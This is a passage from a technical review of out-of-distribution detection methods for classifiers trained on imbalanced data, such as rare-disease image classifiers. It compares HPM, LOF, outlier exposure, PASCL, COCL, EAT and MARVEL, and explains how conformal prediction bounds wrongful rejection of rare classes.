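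Scaling does nearly all the work in this example, and it also accounts for most of the gain in the experiments. Peng and colleagues tested each repair separately on a plain classifier, trained in the standard way apart from an adjustment for class frequency. AUROC was:

| Score | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Mahalanobis | 46.49% | 50.40% |
| Shared covariance only | 45.39% | 54.81% |
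| Scaling only | 77.65% | 71.95% |
| HPM (both) | 85.67% | 78.35% |
| Largest softmax share | 81.32% | 67.96% |
| Energy | 85.06% | 73.44% |

The rise from 46.49% to 85.67% on CIFAR-10-LT started from raw Mahalanobis, which was slightly worse than chance. Plain energy reached 85.06% without any of these repairs, only 0.61 points below HPM. HPM's advantage of 4.91 points on CIFAR-100-LT, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, is more convincing. It was the best score there for all seven models trained without outlier examples.

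HPM was less reliable elsewhere. For one specially trained model on CIFAR-10-LT, the energy score reached 90.17% and HPM 86.78%. On CIFAR-100-LT, a model trained on outlier examples reached 67.22% with energy but only 51.42% with HPM. On near outliers from a 100-class version of ImageNet, HPM raised the plain classifier from 52.85% to 63.47%, which is still poor. More elaborate models reached between 74.92% and 88.26% with HPM, so a better distance formula doesn't make up for weak features.

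Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should test complicated training methods against a plain classifier with a good detection score. The CIFAR-100-LT results support this argument, since the plain classifier with HPM reached about 95% of the best AUROC in the comparison with much less training time.

But the paper doesn't report retention for rare classes. It gives average AUROC and FPR95, classification accuracy and a measure of training efficiency. HPM could still reject images from rare classes because it keeps a separate centre for each class, and a centre estimated from five images remains inaccurate. The shared covariance also comes mostly from the common classes. If a rare disease varies more in appearance than the common ones, HPM will underestimate its spread and reject too many of its images.

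### Nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour score needs no average or covariance. It measures the distance from an image's features to those of its *k*th closest training image:

$$S(x)=-\lVert h(x)-h_{(k)}\rVert$$

If *k* is 50 and a disease has only 20 training images, the fiftieth-nearest neighbour must come from another class. The score then measures the gap between two diseases, even for a typical case of the rare disease. A smaller *k* avoids this, but images in a small class still lie farther apart. If a class has 100 times fewer images spread over the same region, typical distances between neighbours are 10 times as long in two dimensions and about 1.6 times as long in ten.

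Local outlier factor (LOF) tries to correct for this by comparing an image's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. In simplified form:

| Image | Distance to neighbours | Neighbours' own spacing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Rare class | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Outlier near the common class | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Outlier near the rare class | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |

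Distance alone can't separate the rare image from the outlier near the common class, since both are 3 away from their neighbours. LOF separates them easily, but it scores the outlier near the rare class as only slightly unusual. The correction flags fewer rare images by mistake, partly at the expense of missing more of the outliers around them.

### When the smaller group gets fewer flags

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested how group size affects different detectors. They simulated two groups of 1,000 data points with 15 features each. Five features showed which group a point belonged to, five separated outliers from normal points, and five were irrelevant. At first, both groups contained the same proportion of outliers, either 5% or 10%.

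The researchers then deleted points at random from one group, in steps from 1% to 80%, and tuned each detector again. The detectors always flagged as many points as there were true outliers, so fewer flags in one group meant more in the other. The main results were:

| Detector | How it finds outliers | Effect on the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | Compares local spacing | Fewer flags; wrongful flags rise in the larger group |
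| Isolation forest | Counts the random cuts needed to separate a point from the rest | Many more flags, including wrongful ones |
| Autoencoder | Compresses a point and measures how badly it reconstructs it | More flags, but less extreme than isolation forest |
| FairOD | Autoencoder trained to flag both groups at similar rates | Little change |

Isolation forest gives the smaller group higher anomaly scores because a few random cuts can separate points in a sparse region. The autoencoder learns to compress the larger group well because that group contributes most of the training error. LOF errs in the opposite direction. As the smaller group becomes sparser, its outliers no longer look unusually far from the normal points around them, as the last row of the LOF example shows.

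However, LOF can also wrongly flag small groups. In another experiment, the researchers altered some points in one group to resemble the other, which broke the group into many small clusters, and LOF wrongly flagged more and more of them. It might also wrongly flag cases of a rare disease with several distinct subtypes, even if it handled a single compact class well.

The study used simulated data and detectors that find outliers within a dataset, without a classifier or known classes, so its results can't be used to predict how many dermatofibromas a skin-lesion system would reject. They show that rarity alone doesn't determine the direction of the error.

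Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, found similar variation in 63,233 photographs of faces. On one collection, an autoencoder flagged people with beards more than three times as often as other people. Another detector, which measures distance from a single learned centre, flagged them only 1.27 times as often on the same photographs. The order was reversed for people with grey hair, whom the autoencoder flagged 1.05 times as often as other people and the other detector 2.45 times as often. A developer who switches detectors to protect one rare class may therefore harm another.

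### Which corrections recover rare inputs

Several of these corrections work on a classifier that has already finished training:

| Correction | What it needs | Evidence about rare classes or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Class-frequency correction by Jiang and colleagues | Class counts | Better separation of rare classes from outliers with GradNorm |
| Bias term with the same γ for every class | Class counts and a detector that estimates $P(\text{known}\mid x)$ | Average results only |
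| Bias term with a different γ for each class | The same, plus values from another trained model | Average results only |
| HPM | Features of the training images | Average results only |
| LOF | Features of the training images | Fewer flags on a smaller group in simulations |

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing whether the frequency correction helps rare classes. They divided the known classes into groups with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20, then compared each group with the same outliers. The correction improved GradNorm in all three groups, but most of the overall gain came from the rarest. This is good evidence that the correction can move rare images above outliers in the ranking.

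The group results are weaker evidence about a deployed system because they use FPR95, which sets a separate threshold for each group to keep 95% of its images. A clinic with one threshold for all diseases needs to know how many rare images pass it. The correction could improve the ranking within the rarest group and still leave most of that group's images below the shared threshold.

Liu and colleagues counted wrongful rejections at a shared threshold set to catch 95% of outliers. Their method rejected fewer rare-class images than the detectors they compared it with. But those counts come from the version built into training, so they don't show that the correction applied after training would recover the same images. Liu and colleagues also say that the imbalance remained partly unsolved.

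Average AUROC can improve while rare classes get worse. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes, and a new score raises AUROC by 2 points for nine of them but lowers it by 10 points for the class that was rarest in training. The average still rises by 0.8 points, which is more than HPM's gain over energy on CIFAR-10-LT.

Some test procedures also leave out the images most at risk of being wrongly rejected. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compare outliers only with known-class images that the classifier labels correctly, so that a detector gets no credit for flagging ordinary mistakes. This is a sensible way to study outlier detection on its own, but a classifier that has seen few examples of a disease will often mislabel it. The procedure would therefore drop many images of that disease before counting how many the detector rejected.

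## Training the classifier to keep rare classes apart from outliers

Corrections after training don't help much if the network's features hardly differ between a rare disease and an outlier. Developers can instead train the network so that the features differ more. Most such methods train it on a collection of outliers alongside the known classes. This works well for common classes, but the simplest version can harm rare ones.

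### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on labelled images from the known classes and on unlabelled images from elsewhere. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, call it a cornerstone of later methods. With *K* known classes, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_y(x)\;+\;\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(\tilde{x})\right)$$

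where *x* is a known-class image with the correct label *y*, $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier, and λ sets the weight of the outlier term. Training averages both terms over many images.

The first term falls as the softmax probability of the correct class rises. The outlier term is lowest when every class has the same probability. With ten classes, the term is 2.30 if each class has a probability of 10%, and 4.15 if one class has 91% and the others have 1% each. The detector uses the largest softmax probability as its score, which should be near 100% for known-class images and near 10% for outliers.

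A network can give two images different shares only if their features differ. Suppose *a* images of one class and *b* outliers have the same features. If every image counts individually, their total loss is lowest when the class gets a share of

$$\frac{a+\lambda b/K}{a+\lambda b}$$

Here are two invented groups, with ten classes and λ = 0.5:

| | Images of the class | Outliers with the same features | Score for the whole group |
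|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 1,000 | 100 | 96% |
| Rare class | 10 | 100 | 25% |

Without the outliers, both classes would get a share of 100%. Adding them barely affects the common class, and the 100 outliers that resemble it pass the detector with a score of 96%. The rare class drops to 25%, not far above the 10% meant for outliers, so the detector will probably flag all ten of its images. Better features would separate the rare images from the outliers, but ten images contribute so little to the total loss that training barely improves those features.

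Wang and colleagues found the pattern we would expect from this explanation. They trained a network with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT, the uneven set of small photographs from the previous section, and plotted the features of test images and outliers. Rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with the outliers, while common classes such as airplanes and cars were clearly separate from them. When they trained on the balanced version, all ten classes were separate from the outliers. They suggest that rare classes overlap with outliers because both get low-confidence predictions, although a plot can't establish the cause.

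AUROC fell from 96.68% with balanced training data to 89.92% with imbalanced data. The balanced set also has about four times as many images, so the imbalance may not explain the whole drop. Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three standard methods for improving recognition of rare classes, and none of them raised AUROC.

### PASCL

Wang and colleagues proposed PASCL, which adds a loss term that moves the features of rare classes away from those of outliers. For an image *x* from a rare class, the extra term is

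$$L_c(x)=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{s(x,p)/t}}{\sum_{a\in A}e^{s(x,a)/t}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between two feature vectors, and *t* is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to 0.1. *P* contains other images of the same class, and *A* contains all other rare-class images and the outliers.

Suppose *A* contains one image from the rare image's own class, with a similarity to it of 0.5, and one outlier, with a similarity of 0.4. The fraction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.1, the fraction is 99.9% and the loss is almost zero.

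PASCL applies this term only to the half of the classes with the fewest images. The common classes would otherwise dominate it, even though their features are already well separated from those of the outliers. The term also never pulls outliers towards each other, because outliers as different as a street scene and a close-up of fabric need not share features.

After this training, the developer copies the network's normalisation layers and its last layer, then briefly trains the copies on known-class images, adjusting for class frequency. Each test image goes through the network twice, once with the original layers to produce the detection score and once with the copies to predict the class.

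On ImageNet-LT, a 1,000-class training set with uneven class sizes, PASCL raised accuracy on rare classes by 15.4 percentage points over outlier exposure and accuracy on common classes by only 0.4. But slightly more than half of the overall accuracy gain came from training the copied layers, which play no part in detection. AUROC over all known classes rose by only 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues don't report retention for rare classes, so it is unclear how many rare images the detector stopped rejecting.

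Their FPR95 also treats outliers as positive, so it is the share of known-class images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. On ImageNet-LT this was 87.5%. The classifier correctly named 89.6% of the known-class images that passed, so only about 11% of all known-class images both passed and were named correctly. Wang and colleagues measured the higher accuracy on rare classes without rejecting any images, so it would help few patients at such a strict threshold.

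### COCL

Outlier exposure marks outliers by low confidence, which rare classes often have anyway. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, instead give the outliers a class of their own. For an outlier, the loss becomes

$$-\log p_{K+1}(\tilde{x})$$

and the detection score is one minus the share of this extra class. An image that could show either of two rare diseases can still get a high score, as long as the outlier class has a small share.

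A classifier with a plain outlier class still tends to give that class too much probability for rare-class images and too little for outliers that resemble common classes. Calibrated outlier class learning (COCL) adds two training losses to reduce these errors. One uses a learned reference point for each rare class. It pulls images of that class towards the point and pushes them away from outliers and the reference points of other rare classes. This loss can pull a rare image towards its class even if the training batch contains no other image of that class.

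The other loss requires each outlier to be closer, by a set margin, to the most distant outlier in the batch than to a randomly chosen common-class image. This pulls outliers together, which PASCL deliberately avoids.

After training, COCL applies the class-frequency correction from the previous section, which subtracts $\tau\log \pi_c$ from each class's raw number. For the outlier class, it replaces $\pi_c$ with 1, so that raw number doesn't change. A disease with 1% of the training images gains 4.6 points when τ is 1. The effect on three invented images, with one common class (99%) and one rare class (1%), is:

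| Image | Raw numbers (common, rare, outlier) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 1, 2, 4 | 16% | 93% |
| Outlier resembling the common disease | 3, −2, 4 | 27% | 38% |
| Outlier resembling the rare disease | 1, 1, 5 | 4% | 65% |

Before the correction, the rare disease scores below one of the outliers. Afterwards, it scores above both outliers, but the score of the outlier that resembles it also rises a lot. That outlier would pass a threshold of 60%.

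Miao and colleagues compared rare and common classes with outliers separately, which the PASCL paper doesn't do:

| Known classes compared with outliers | Measure | Outlier exposure | Plain outlier class | COCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, CIFAR-10-LT | AUROC | 82.60% | 84.84% | 91.91% |
| Rare, CIFAR-10-LT | FPR95 | 72.10% | 52.73% | 34.30% |
| Common, CIFAR-10-LT | FPR95 | 20.57% | 22.67% | 19.59% |
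| Rare, CIFAR-100-LT | FPR95 | 92.48% | 82.53% | 77.01% |
| Common, CIFAR-100-LT | FPR95 | 70.17% | 67.94% | 66.01% |

This is good evidence that COCL helps separate rare classes from outliers. On CIFAR-10-LT, it halved the share of outliers that pass when the threshold keeps 95% of rare-class images, with almost no change for common classes. But each group again has its own threshold, so these figures don't show how many images from each group a shared threshold would keep. On CIFAR-100-LT, most outliers still pass.

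### EAT

COCL puts every outlier in one class, although the outliers may have nothing in common. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) instead uses several outlier classes, 3 for CIFAR-10-LT and 30 for each of the larger benchmarks. The outlier images have no labels, so each one is labelled during training with the outlier class that currently has the highest output for it, and training then reinforces that choice. The label can change later. The detection score is one minus the sum of the outlier-class shares. Google's dermatology system does the same with its 68 rare-disease categories, but *EAT*'s outlier classes have no medical meaning.

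EAT also makes extra training images for rare classes. It cuts a patch from a rare-class image and pastes it onto an outlier or a common-class image. The result keeps the rare label:

$$x_{\text{new}}=M\odot x_{\text{background}}+(1-M)\odot x_{\text{rare}}$$

The mask *M* is 1 where the background remains and 0 where the rare patch covers it. If all the training photographs of a rare bird show a lake, the network may learn to recognise the lake. Pasting the bird onto streets and kitchens stops the background from helping to identify it. A patch may miss the bird, so the pasted images count for only 5% as much as ordinary ones in training.

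Wei and colleagues tested this method on everyday photographs, and it may not work for medical images. The area around a lesion can matter to the diagnosis, and a patch of retina on a street scene is not a valid retinal image. Training on such pictures might also teach the network to accept invalid inputs.

EAT averages the predictions of three final classifiers that share the same features. A last stage of training adjusts the classifiers for class frequency. On CIFAR-10-LT, with house numbers as the outliers, AUROC was 97.92% for the full method, 96.62% without pasted images and 84.91% without the outlier classes. The outlier classes therefore improve detection much more than the pasting does.

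All three papers report accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT:

| Method | Rare-class accuracy, outlier exposure | Rare-class accuracy, new method | Overall AUROC, outlier exposure | Overall AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 20.90% | 36.26% | 66.33% | 68.00% |
| COCL | 7.65% | 28.05% | 68.33% | 71.85% |
| EAT | 20.90% | 34.12% | 66.33% | 69.84% |

The same baseline scores 20.90% in two papers and 7.65% in the other, possibly because they separate rare from common classes differently, so the COCL row can't be compared with the others. EAT is slightly worse than PASCL on rare classes but better on common ones (59.46% against 54.73%). The main EAT paper gives no separate retention or detection results for rare classes.

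A method that detects outliers better on average can still pass and correctly name fewer known-class images. When the detectors caught 95% of outliers on ImageNet-LT, EAT rejected 87.6% of known-class images and PASCL rejected 87.5%. Of the known-class images that passed, EAT named 77.8% correctly and PASCL 89.6%, so PASCL did better overall at this threshold. Wei and colleagues attribute such results to EAT keeping more known-class images, but that can't explain this case, because both methods kept almost the same share. A more likely reason is that PASCL scores each image by its largest softmax probability, so it also rejects known-class images that the classifier can't clearly assign to one class.

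### How MARVEL works

Anudeep and Sundaresan published MARVEL in July 2026 and tested it on medical images, which none of the three earlier papers did. They trained one version on each of three datasets and removed images so that the largest class had 50 times as many as the smallest:

| | Known classes | Training images | Images in the smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina (RFMiD) | 16 | 846 | 4 |
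| Magnified images of skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 6 | 6,585 | 72 |
| Microscope images of bowel tissue (NCT-CRC) | 6 | 15,555 | 170 |

In MARVEL, one shared network turns each image into a list of features, which four small classifiers, called experts, take as input. Three experts predict the image's class, and the fourth only separates known classes from outliers.

To remove the length bias described in the previous section, the network scales every feature vector to length one. Each class *c* has an average direction $\mu_c$ and a concentration $\kappa_c$, which is high if the class's images point in nearly the same direction and low if they vary. An ordinary cosine classifier uses only the angle between an image and the average direction. MARVEL computes the raw number

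$$z_c=\log C(\kappa_c)-\log C(\lVert\kappa_c\mu_c+x\rVert)$$

where *x* is the scaled feature vector. *C* is the constant that makes the probabilities in a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions, add up to one. The formula measures how much this constant would change if the image joined the class.

The formula is easiest to follow with only three features. These are the raw numbers for a compact class and a varied one:

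| Angle from the class's average direction | Compact class (κ = 20) | Varied class (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 60° | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 90° | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The compact class loses almost all of its score between 0° and 90°, while the varied class loses about two-thirds. An unusual case of a disease with a varied appearance therefore keeps more of its score. But four images of a rare disease give a poor estimate of how much its appearance varies. Anudeep and Sundaresan prove that the formula approaches the cosine classifier as κ grows.

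The three naming experts use the same formula but differ in how strongly their training favours rare classes. Each minimises

$$\log\left(1+\sum_{c\ne y}e^{\,z_c-z_y+\tau\log(\pi_c/\pi_y)}\right)$$

where *y* is the correct class, $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class *c*, and τ is 0, 1 or 2. Take a rare disease with one training image for every 50 of a common disease. With τ = 1, its raw number must exceed the common disease's by an extra 3.9 (the logarithm of 50) to reach the same loss as with τ = 0. With τ = 2, it must exceed it by an extra 7.8. The expert with τ = 0 does best on common classes, the one with τ = 2 favours rare classes, and the one with τ = 1 falls between them. MARVEL averages their probabilities to name the class.

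Each naming expert also has an extra outlier class, as in COCL. The outlier expert is a single layer with two outputs, known and outlier. Half of every training batch is outliers, so this expert trains on equal numbers of both. MARVEL averages the three naming experts' outlier probabilities, then averages the result with the outlier expert's. For example, if the naming experts give a rare-disease image outlier probabilities of 70%, 40% and 10%, their average is 40%. If the outlier expert gives it 10%, the final outlier probability is 25% and the detection score is 75%.

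Removing the outlier expert reduced AUROC from 88.70% to 79.63% on the retinal images and by about 11 points on the other two datasets. Using three naming experts instead of one improved detection, but adding a fourth made it slightly worse.

MARVEL's new formula also improved accuracy, although the paper doesn't fully explain why. On the retinal images, accuracy was 50.26% with a cosine classifier, 58.63% with an ordinary von Mises–Fisher classifier and 65.96% with MARVEL's formula. Anudeep and Sundaresan describe the first two classifiers as functionally equivalent, but their accuracy differs by about eight percentage points, so details such as scaling may matter as much as the formula's mathematical form.

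### MARVEL's results

The paper's headline result is a reduction in average FPR95 of 8.45% on retinal images, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on tissue images. These are differences in percentage points. They compare MARVEL with COCL on the first two datasets and with EAT on the third, which were the runners-up by average AUROC. They were not always the runners-up by FPR95:

| FPR95 | Retina | Skin | Tissue |
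|---|---|---|---|
| MARVEL, classes left out of training | 91.15% | 94.68% | 83.93% |
| MARVEL, related images from another source | 0.52% | 3.45% | 18.90% |
| MARVEL, more distant medical images | 0.00% | 49.78% | 56.09% |
| MARVEL, artificially damaged images | 13.85% | 16.33% | 22.55% |
| MARVEL, everyday photographs | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MARVEL, average | 21.11% | 32.85% | 36.49% |
| Method used for the headline comparison | 29.56% (COCL) | 45.87% (COCL) | 73.39% (EAT) |
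| Lowest average of any other method | 29.56% (COCL) | 45.34% (PASCL) | 52.05% (COCL) |

Compared with the lowest average of any other method, the reductions are 8.45, 12.49 and 15.56 points. The tissue result is still a clear improvement, but less than half the headline figure of 36.90 points. In the tissue test, EAT missed 96.51% of everyday photographs and COCL missed 0.09%. That difference alone accounts for about 19 of the 36.90 points.

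The averages also hide how badly MARVEL detects diseases left out of training. On skin images, a threshold that accepts 95% of images from known classes also accepts about 95% of images from the left-out classes, and the AUROC is 54.04%, barely above chance. The other methods do no better, and COCL accepts 94.83% of the left-out images. MARVEL clearly improves on the other methods at this task only for tissue images, where the best of them accepts 91.24%.

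The skin test is also an odd test of rare disease, because one of the classes left out is the ordinary mole, the most common diagnosis in the full dataset. The paper lists melanoma both among the known classes and among those left out. The second entry may be a mistake, because squamous cell carcinoma, the dataset's eighth diagnosis, is on neither list.

MARVEL's success at rejecting related images may also have a drawback. For skin, these were smartphone photographs of similar skin cancers, and MARVEL rejected almost all of them. This might have prevented errors if the classifier fails on phone pictures, or it might have excluded cancers that the classifier could have identified correctly. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on those photographs.

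The results for naming known diseases are more encouraging:

| Dataset | Accuracy, MARVEL | Accuracy, best other method | Balanced accuracy, MARVEL | Balanced accuracy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 66.49% | 60.30% | 50.52% | 43.94% |
| Skin | 72.88% | 70.67% | 67.18% | 66.19% |
| Tissue | 77.02% | 71.75% | 89.38% | 84.36% |

The paper's bar chart of accuracy on rare classes also shows MARVEL leading on all three datasets, with nearly 95% on tissue. Outlier exposure and PASCL have accuracy close to zero on the rarest retinal diseases. MARVEL still misclassifies about half the images of a typical retinal disease.

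Anudeep and Sundaresan measured this accuracy without rejecting any images, and they don't report retention for rare classes. If MARVEL correctly classifies 60% of the images of a rare disease but the detector rejects half of that disease's images, end-to-end recall could be from 10% to 50%, depending on which images the detector rejects.

### Dependence on the training outliers

MARVEL's training outliers were photographs of 100 kinds of everyday objects and scenes. It detected everyday photographs from a different collection almost perfectly but had great difficulty detecting diseases it had not been trained on. Anudeep and Sundaresan acknowledge that the outlier expert's performance may depend on how diverse and representative its training images are. They also suggest that COCL's single outlier class may overfit the training outliers, but MARVEL's naming experts have such a class too.

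Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100-LT, COCL reduced FPR95 from 80.98% to 54.46% when the outliers were house numbers. When the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which resemble the known classes, its FPR95 was 93.88%, slightly worse than the 93.53% for outlier exposure.

Images of other diseases might be better training outliers for a clinic than photographs of furniture. Google's dermatology researchers used images of rare diseases this way, but a collection of unlabelled clinical images may also contain known diseases. Suppose a developer has 30 labelled dermatofibromas and adds 10,000 unlabelled skin images as outliers. If 0.5% of those show dermatofibromas, the training data contains 50 dermatofibromas marked as outliers and only 30 marked as known, which would teach the network to reject the disease. The same mistake would have little effect on a common disease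 with thousands of labelled images.

Anudeep and Sundaresan mention VOS and NPOS, two methods that generate artificial outliers during training. These methods don't need an outside collection, so the developer no longer has to check thousands of images for known diseases, but does have to decide how far from the known classes the outliers should lie. Outliers that lie too far away are as easy to detect as images of furniture, while those that lie too close may cover the normal variation of a rare disease. The developer can't tell from four training images where that variation ends, so placing outliers just beyond them could teach the network to reject the next patient with the disease.

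### How much of the gain needs special training

Some of the improvement on rare classes is available much more cheaply. Miao and colleagues tested the parts of COCL separately on CIFAR-10-LT:

| Version | Rare-class accuracy | Overall AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outlier class | 56.52% | 89.91% | 41.13% |
| With the two extra training losses | 57.30% | 91.74% | 33.85% |
| With the correction after training | 76.57% | 92.06% | 34.41% |
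| With both | 77.90% | 93.28% | 30.88% |

The correction after training provides nearly all the gain in naming rare classes. It also improves detection about as much as the two training losses do, although combining them works best. A developer who already has a classifier with an outlier class should therefore try the correction before retraining. But all four versions had already learned from outliers, so the table doesn't show that a developer can skip outlier training.

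Wei and colleagues offer evidence that a good classifier isn't enough. They took two strong methods for uneven data, RIDE and GLMC, and measured how well each detected outliers with and without EAT on CIFAR-100-LT:

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 48.49% | 66.18% |
| RIDE with EAT | 47.94% | 72.41% |
| GLMC | 54.51% | 65.01% |
| GLMC with EAT | 52.30% | 73.07% |

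GLMC was much more accurate than RIDE but slightly worse at detecting outliers. Adding EAT improved detection by six to eight points but slightly reduced accuracy.

However, the detection score matters as well as the training. With Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis, the distance score from the previous section, a plain classifier reached an AUROC of 78.35% on CIFAR-100-LT without any outlier images. Miao and colleagues report 78.25% for COCL. The near tie supports Peng and colleagues' case for a plain baseline, but it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the two papers may have used different test conditions.

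Research on medical images still lacks a test of a plain classifier with the improved distance score, which would show how much of MARVEL's advantage comes from its training. Anudeep and Sundaresan didn't run that test, but they did try several detection scores on MARVEL's own features. On the retinal images, ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached only 71.50%, compared with 90.87% for MARVEL's usual score.

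## Separate thresholds and error guarantees for rare classes

A detector with a single threshold can draw most of its wrongful rejections from one rare class, even if its score is good. The skin classifier BinaryHeads has a separate threshold for each disease, but its developers tuned them for balanced accuracy, which doesn't limit how many new cases of a disease the system rejects. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does set such a limit. It works with any classifier and any score, but it needs calibration cases from every known class and assumes that future cases will resemble them.

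### Ranking an image among known cases

Suppose a developer has held back 99 images of dermatofibromas as a calibration set. The developer also has a score that measures how much an image looks like that disease, such as its closeness to the class's average features. For a new image *x*, the system counts the calibration images that score no higher than *x* and computes a conformal p-value:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_k(x_i)\le s_k(x)\}}{n_k+1}$$

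Here $s_k$ is the score for class *k*, and $n_k$ is the number of calibration images in that class. If three of the 99 score no higher than the new image, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. This means that the image would be unusual for a dermatofibroma, not that it has a 4% probability of showing one.

The developer picks a limit α, such as 5%. The system excludes dermatofibroma if the p-value is at most α, runs the same test for every other known class, and flags the image only if it has excluded every known class. *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds a combined classifier and detector on this rule. If one or more classes remain, the system lists them.

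To see why this limits wrongful rejections, suppose the new image does show a dermatofibroma. Together with the calibration images, there are now 100 images of the disease. Nothing distinguishes the new one in advance, so it is equally likely to have any rank and has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest, the ranks that lead to exclusion. The system therefore excludes the correct class for at most 5% of dermatofibromas on average. It can't flag more than that, because it flags an image only when it excludes every class. If it excludes dermatofibroma but not mole, it accepts the image with the wrong label.

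The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that data collected over time or across locations often violate this assumption. The guarantee can hold even with a poor score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook draft (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), shows that guarantees of this kind hold even when the model fits the data extremely poorly. However, a poor score will miss more outliers, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many.

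The guarantee is weaker if the system ranks a new image among calibration images from all classes. The 5% limit then applies to a random image from the whole mix, so the error rate for a rare class can exceed 5%, as the earlier bound on overall retention showed.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem on ImageNet photographs in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*. They used pooled calibration to produce lists of possible labels meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The lists contained the correct label for 89.8% of all images, but for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs.

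### Nine cases, nineteen cases and more

The smallest possible p-value for a class with *n* calibration cases is 1/(*n* + 1). With 9 cases, that is 0.10, so a system with a 5% limit can never exclude the class. The system flags an image only after excluding every class, so one such class prevents it from flagging any image, even one that belongs to none of the classes.

With 19 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which is low enough for the system to exclude the class. It does so for any image that scores below all 19. The threshold is set by the single lowest-scoring case, so it depends heavily on which 19 cases the developer happened to collect.

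The average of 5% hides this variation. The realised rate is above *r* if none of the 19 calibration cases comes from the lowest-scoring share *r* of the disease, which has probability $(1-r)^{19}$. This equals 5% when *r* is 14.6%. In other words, one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold that wrongly excludes the class for more than 14.6% of its cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general formula, a beta distribution:

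$$\text{realised rate}\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

For a 5% limit, it gives:

| Calibration cases in the class | Smallest p-value | Average rate of wrongful exclusion | Rate that one calibration set in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 5% | 14.6% |
| 39 | 0.025 | 5% | 11.6% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5% | 9.0% |
| 199 | 0.005 | 5% | 7.8% |

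A system with many rare classes will probably, by chance, have an unusually high error rate on at least one of them. If each of 26 classes has 19 calibration cases, there is a 74% chance that at least one class has an error rate above 14.6%.

These numbers are hard to reach for a developer with only 30 images of a disease. Setting aside 19 for calibration leaves 11 for training, and a network trained on so few may produce poor scores for the disease. Raising the error limit to α = 10% reduces the calibration requirement to 9 images, but the permitted error rate for the rare disease is then twice that for the other classes.

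MMDCP uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance and computes each class's average and spread from the same images it uses for ranking. Those images pull the average towards themselves, so they look closer to it than a new case of the same disease does. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks exchangeability. They prove the exact guarantee for a version that uses the true average and spread, and study how quickly the practical version approaches it.

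For a rare class, the actual error rate can be far above the intended 5%. Suppose 19 images have 512 independent features that each follow a bell curve. By a rough calculation, about 90% of new cases of the disease would be farther from the average than all 19 images, so the system would wrongly rule out the disease in those cases.

Cross-conformal methods use all thirty images for both training and calibration. They divide the images into, say, ten parts, train ten models that each leave out a different part, and score each image with the model that wasn't trained on it. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that such methods need more computation and lack the exact guarantee that a separate calibration set provides.

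### Guarantees with high probability

A hospital has only one calibration set, so a limit that holds on average over all possible calibration sets may not be very reassuring. Bates and colleagues therefore raise the p-values enough for the limit to hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Higher p-values mean fewer exclusions, so the detector misses more outliers.

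This adjustment can require more calibration cases than a rare class has. In one version, the smallest possible p-value becomes $1-\delta^{2/n}$, where δ is the permitted share of bad calibration sets. With δ = 10%, a class needs 90 cases before the system can exclude it at the 5% limit. That adjustment covers every value of α at once. A developer who fixes α at 5% in advance and sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score needs only 45 cases, the smallest n for which $0.95^n$ is at most 10%.

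A clinic might instead want to set a limit, *α*, on the share of flags that are mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of *m* images. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *kα/m*, then flags the images with the *k* smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the limit holds on average over calibration sets. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 20% limit, 18% of flags were wrong and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

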